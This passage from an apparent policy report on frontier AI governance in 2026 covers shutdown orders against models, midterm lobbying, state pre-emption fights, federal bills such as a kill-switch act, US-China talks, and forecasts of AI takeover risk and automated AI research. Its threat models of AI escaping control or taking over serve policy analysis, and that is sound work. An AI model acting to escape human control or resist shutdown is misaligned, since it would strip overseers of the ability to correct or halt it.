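Amodei now proposes a law that would fill most of the gaps. It would require companies to assess risks before training or internal use, and would let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release. None of the American measures in the table gives a government that power.

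### Strong powers without a settled process

The events of 2026 support the view that governments still have power over the companies within their reach. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening, and OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without a formal order. Both companies need American customers, data centres and staff, so neither could easily move out of the government's reach. Recalling a hosted model is also clearly still technically possible.

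But the US government used this power against one company, on evidence it did not publish, and withdrew the order after only 18 days. It has not passed a lasting law. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that Washington still has no trusted process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedies. Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use new models. Rozenshtein wrote that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a procedure.

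Governments could also weaken this power by using it carelessly. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that the June shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A hospital that lost its security tools without warning might reasonably choose an open-weight model next time. If enough customers did the same, switching off American hosted models would affect fewer people.

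## Political support, lobbying and public opinion

Whether Congress sets those standards depends on politics, which follows a different timetable from the spread of chips and model weights.

### Kingdon's model and the window that opened with ChatGPT

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He described three largely independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem government should solve, often after a disaster. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes long before anyone wants them. Elections, public mood and organised interests change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

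Political windows often close quickly, because attention moves on or politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. They can reopen after the next disaster or election, though the technical window for some measures may have closed by then.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the first window for regulating frontier AI had been too small for what safety advocates tried to pass. The window opened with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By late 2024, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the EU's AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

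Leicht thought advocates had asked for strict rules too early. The rules would have imposed costs immediately to prevent harms that had not yet happened, so few voters would have noticed a benefit. Some warnings, particularly about AI helping create pathogens, had sounded more urgent than the evidence justified, which damaged the advocates' credibility. The fight over SB 1047 also left an organised opposition. He would have used the first window to build and protect government testing institutes. He conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents to warn people first.

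By late 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and Congress had several bills to choose from. But opponents of regulation were also better funded.

### Election money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

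Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These totals are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him. His defeat may still have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI laws.

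The industry's supporters were less confident by the autumn. An Intercept analysis, relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In one exception, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The money probably has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known.

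Companies' calls for binding rules are evidence that the window is opening, but their executives' political donations make that evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI has endorsed state safety laws, while its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million in this election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. The money was the Brockmans' rather than OpenAI's, and donors can have many reasons for supporting a party. Still, legislators who hear that the industry wants regulation have reason to ask which rules it wants and who will fund the campaign against them.

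Lobbying has grown in Europe too. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Only part of that spending concerns AI, because the figure covers all digital policy. The French and German governments also lobbied successfully for weaker rules on the models that underlie chatbots, because they were worried about competitiveness.

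### The economy's growing stake in AI

The money invested in AI gives politicians a reason to avoid anything that might stop its growth. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and the companies have since raised their spending plans. The midterm results unsettled investors who see data-centre construction as a pillar of the American economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Some members of Congress already worry about a crash, and in October House progressives introduced a resolution opposing any bailout if the AI boom collapses.

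People and governments also rely on AI companies' products. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its products regularly. When the Commerce Department began to relax its June order against Anthropic, federal agencies and national laboratories were among the first customers whose access it restored.

This dependence is a serious obstacle to halting training, because a halt would directly threaten the investments. It is a much weaker argument against incident reports or audits, which cost little compared with a data centre. Chatham House also notes that AI is still a small part of the world economy, so governments do not yet depend on it in the way that made fossil fuels so hard to give up.

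### The fight over state laws

Because Congress has done little, much of the political fight is over pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. The industry's clearest defeat came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz had proposed a ten-year ban, with support from the Trump administration, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated it down to five years and then moved to delete it, according to The 19th. Opponents ranged from the Heritage Foundation to a network for victims of sexual assault.

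Many of them were worried about children's safety and deepfakes. The vote therefore shows that senators did not want to stop states from regulating AI while Congress did nothing. It is weaker evidence that they would support strict rules for frontier models.

The White House then tried to restrain the states without a new statute. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends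 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Pressure can work even if the legal theory behind it is doubtful. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

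Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain about the number of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But that argument applies mainly to laws on everyday uses of AI, not to the frontier laws in California and New York.

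### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms and will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, The Free Press Journal reports, though some counts were not final.

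In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. In the same poll, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

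An exit poll can show that people who voted distrust AI and that politicians take a risk by appearing too close to the industry, but it cannot show which rules those voters want. Most reports say the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer. The poll also cannot show that AI decided the election, because a lifelong Democrat could call the issue crucial and still vote as usual. Nazzaro and Frazin note that the economy, high petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy concerned voters more.

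The ballot measures are better evidence of what people want, because people voted on specific rules. But communities that hold such votes are likely to be those where opposition is already strong. The rules also concern construction and energy use, and do not affect models trained in existing data centres. Analysts expect some projects to move to other states.

Leicht's point about costs and benefits helps explain why data centres became the main issue. Limiting construction gives residents a benefit they can see, whereas an audit of a frontier model protects them from something they hope will never happen. Politicians could therefore calm much of the public anger without regulating frontier models. No frontier safety bill had got as far as a bill on federal permits. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance that bill, which would also protect electricity customers from the costs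 of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The bills before Congress

The main federal proposals differ greatly in strictness.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety plans, incident reports and audits; allow emergency orders against a model | Introduced in the House in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
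| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down; let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Introduced in the House in July; Lieu plans to pursue it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September |

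The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed. Under the original version, every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents and publish information about each new model. Companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and be audited every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion that had spent $10 billion would have to give a licensed outside verifier access to their records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

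The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That is a sensible aim, but existing benchmarks aren't enough to make that judgment. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then in less than eight months a developer could match a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today without reaching the threshold.

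The bill's emergency power would address many of the complaints about the June order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. However, "imminent" is a high standard, and the jailbreak that prompted the June order might not have met it.

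Pre-emption has divided the bill's sponsors. The original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

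In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Keith's report of 2 December, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

The other two bills also have problems. A kill switch would not reach copies that people have downloaded, a limit it shares with the June order. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without permission. Existing models have done both to some degree, so the bill could cover systems now in use, depending on how it combines its criteria.

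Disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience that large developers and safety advocates already support both.

### Talks with China and the rivalry argument

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether the dialogue had held a formal session by early December.

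The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A promise about military decisions does not limit the training of frontier models, and it would be hard to verify. The same week, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against new American chip controls.

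Opponents often argue that national rules are futile because China would carry on and take the lead. Chatham House, which does not argue against national rules, explains why an enforceable treaty is unlikely for now. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who examine secret weights and training methods. Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis.

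One reply is that American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a domestic law would cover much of the frontier even if China did nothing. Another is that China already requires some AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, so American developers would not be the only ones facing rules. A third is that a treaty like the one Barnett has in mind would start with inspecting chips and data centres rather than secret weights.

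Talks with China can also be useful without a treaty. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Liccardo plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on testing and verification.

Rivalry with China is a much stronger argument against a long halt than against incident reporting. A company that reports a break-in to an agency gives up very little to a Chinese competitor, as long as the agency keeps the technical details secret.

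### What divided government allows

Public alarm has not yet led to a federal law on frontier safety. The AI measures closest to passing in December were the chip controls in the defence package, which stem more from rivalry with China and the Nvidia scandal than from fear of the models.

President Trump is the main obstacle to stricter regulation. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and he prefers a voluntary accord with the companies. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the override, it would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill he was willing to sign would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four Republicans.

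Those four may not be hard to find if the bill is modest. John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, and Ted Cruz have been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies responsible for reducing harm from their models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Democrats could also attach a reporting rule to a spending or defence bill that the president would be reluctant to veto.

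The new majority's committees don't need the president's signature to subpoena companies' incident records and the evidence behind the June order. But several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI, to protect their own control of the subject.

States may act sooner, since the president cannot veto their laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. These states can extend disclosure, audit and incident-reporting requirements to more of the country, though lawsuits and threats to federal money could deter some of them. States are poorly placed to preserve the option of halting frontier AI development, because they cannot negotiate with China or run a national system for tracking chips.

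A serious accident could quickly change votes in Congress, which could then act on the drafts already before it, as it did with a nearly finished drug bill in 1938.

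## Earlier warnings that time was running out, and current forecasts

People have warned since at least 2023 that time to control frontier AI was running out, and some of the deadlines they set have passed.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The industry did not pause, and no government forced it to.

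The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but they didn't say when that might happen, so the lack of a disaster so far doesn't refute them. Officials in 2023 had little public evidence of danger to act on. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the Collingridge dilemma had been a major problem for AI in 2023 and 2024, and Leicht thinks safety advocates asked for strict rules too early.

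The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the institute's earlier proposal, it sets no fixed period.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, is easier to check because it gives a time frame. The company wrote that governments "should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" and that the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". The eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026.

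Anthropic wanted laws that made developers publish their safety policies and test each new generation of models for serious risks. It also wanted some way to verify what companies said, and incentives for them to adopt good policies. It preferred a federal law but suspected Congress would be too slow, so it suggested state laws as a backstop.

By the deadline, California's SB 53 was in force and New York had passed the RAISE Act, though its duties would not begin until 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Congress had passed no equivalent. Governments had therefore required much of the disclosure Anthropic asked for but little of the verification.

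Anthropic's forecast about hacking was good. In October 2024, its best model solved 49 per cent of a set of real-world programming problems, up from about 2 per cent for its model of a year earlier. The company expected its next generation of models to be able to plan over many steps, which would make them more useful for cyberattacks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network in April 2026, the last month before the deadline. Anthropic built Mythos Preview itself, so it knew more than most forecasters about what was coming.

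Its forecast about biological weapons is harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic thought that models gave a would-be attacker only a little more help than existing software and the internet did, but that this extra help was growing rapidly. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This precaution doesn't prove that the model could do so. Kornbluh cites a Stanford biosecurity expert who told the New York Times that a chatbot had described in vivid detail how to release a superbug. An expert can recognise a dangerous plan, but his account doesn't show that a novice could grow the pathogen.

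Anthropic also predicted that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came six weeks after the deadline and fits that description fairly well, though Anthropic, as its target, is not a neutral judge. The order had some effect, since Anthropic added a safeguard in return for the order's withdrawal.

Whether the window closed on time depends on what counts as closing. It was too late for a federal law to prepare for hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview, because they already existed. Within months, people could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so governments could no longer keep that skill from the public. But an American law passed before the deadline might not have prevented this, because GLM-5.3 came from a Chinese company. Governments can still require audits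 and incident reports.

### Deadlines still to come

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, was one of the speakers. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. He said AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

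Hinton's one-year deadline falls in about September 2027, but people may disagree about whether lawmakers have met it. For example, if Congress passed an incident-reporting law in August 2027, it would have acted within the year without slowing AI development.

Predictions about legislation are easier to check. In September, Basu thought federal consensus was almost unimaginable in 2026, and by early December Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, which was about a month away. Because of the recent jump in capabilities, OpenAI had by then endorsed some state bills that it had not supported before.

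The dates in an earlier forecast have also not yet passed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI speeds up AI research until AI systems pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

| Warning | Deadline | Feared cause | Position on 4 December 2026 |
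|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Pause at once, for at least six months | A race to build models nobody can control | No industry-wide pause |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | End of April 2026 | Cyber and biological risks arrive before the laws | Cyber skills arrived; state and EU laws, but no federal one |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Mid-2027 to early 2028 | AI automates AI research | Still running |
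| Lehane, September 2026 | Early January 2027 | AI outpaces the institutions that govern it | No federal law yet |
| Hinton, September 2026 | About September 2027 | AI designs better AI | Still running |

Many warnings have no deadline. In 2025, *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, described the window as rapidly narrowing, and Kornbluh wrote in November 2026 that it was closing. Nobody can show that either claim was wrong, because neither has a date by which the window will have closed. CFG also worried about acting too soon, because it thought the EU's early rules might be premature.

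### Why outcomes are hard to judge

Governments can miss the deadline for containing an AI capability without a disaster occurring. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, most people would have noticed nothing, but no government could recall them afterwards. A warning in April that about four months remained to contain such hacking skills would have been roughly right, even without a catastrophe to confirm it.

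A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If attackers do less damage than people feared, one reason may be that Anthropic's partners had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to look for flaws to repair. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked. That claim is credible only if there is evidence that a particular action reduced the danger, as there was when governments phased out CFCs.

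Forecasts of unlikely events take a long time to test. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent and another at 1 per cent, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, the observer should still give the first expert a 48 per cent chance of being right. That chance would fall to 10 per cent after about 23 such years.

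### Losing control before the harm

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano*. That warning gives a date for the harm, but a government also needs to know when it would lose the ability to prevent it, which could be years earlier.

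In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several dates that people confuse, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions stop mattering, when a takeover becomes visible and when everyone is dead. He thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably won't. He also quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others a gradual loss of influence. Those two outcomes would need very different tests.

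*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, by the safety researcher Paul Christiano (September 2026), put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years. Christiano gave separate figures for the risk of suffering harm. He presented his estimates as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

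By November, Christiano thought the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In a lecture that month, he said there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as including in that figure people being dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. The second figure can be higher than the first because AI could do serious damage without taking over. Wilkins also suggests that 50-50 may be the best odds available, but Christiano gave those odds only for developing AI as fast as possible.

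Christiano's most immediate concern is theft. He says unsophisticated intruders recently got far enough into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a rival country stole that work, it could race ahead while American companies slowed down for safety. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly up to a year. He admits few people share this view. If he is right, governments could lose the option of slowing AI development for safety well before any takeover.

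### A forecast that moved by years in ten months

The AI Futures Project postponed its forecast dates in January 2026, then brought them forward over the rest of the year. The Croatian article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* (tportal), based on the Guardian's reporting, describes the postponement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly further forward in August. The largest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

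The group uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
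|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

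Some of these changes came from judgement as well as new data. In April, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

The November change came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that speed by November had been less than 4 per cent. But METR's range for the overall speed-up is wide, and if AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the factor due to AI could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

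The group's methods also give different dates. Its main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while a projection of how much faster employees say they work gives mid-2028. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors. Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

All the November dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They are not predictions about whether governments will regulate, and a successful pause would not prove them wrong.

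### The slower forecasts

Naam thinks these forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He argues that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR studied Anthropic, so the two sets of evidence come largely from different companies and could both be right.

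The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's survey of the panel in April and May 2026, which defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

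Together, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. AI Futures gives a similar chance of an even more demanding milestone before 2028. Differences in definition can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. The experts answered before METR's November study, which may have changed some of their minds.

### How much time each forecast leaves for a law

The table lists three of the AI Futures Project's dates, each treated as the last moment when a new law could help. July 2027 is one of its November estimates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, mid-2028 is its slowest, and 2034 is its January estimate for superintelligence.

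| Law proposed in December 2026 | Enforceable from | Deadline of July 2027 | Deadline of June 2028 | Deadline of January 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At SB 53's pace | December 2027 | 5 months late | 6 months early | 6 years early |
| At the RAISE Act's pace | October 2028 | 15 months late | 4 months late | 5 years early |
| At the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose models | April 2032 | Almost 5 years late | Almost 4 years late | 21 months early |

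Under the fastest forecast, governments could act in time only by using powers they already have, such as the export law behind the June order. With a deadline of 2050, even the slowest route would leave about 18 years to spare.

The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher is only an approximate deadline. It fits Barnett's position best, because he wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. A government might still be able to shut down data centres after that, but it might have lost other options earlier if model weights were stolen or published.

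Zvi warns against plans that need AI to advance slowly, and against plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A six-month pause that began now would end by the summer of 2027. If superintelligence arrived in 2034, the pause would help only if governments had used it to build something lasting, such as an inspection agency or a system for tracking chips.
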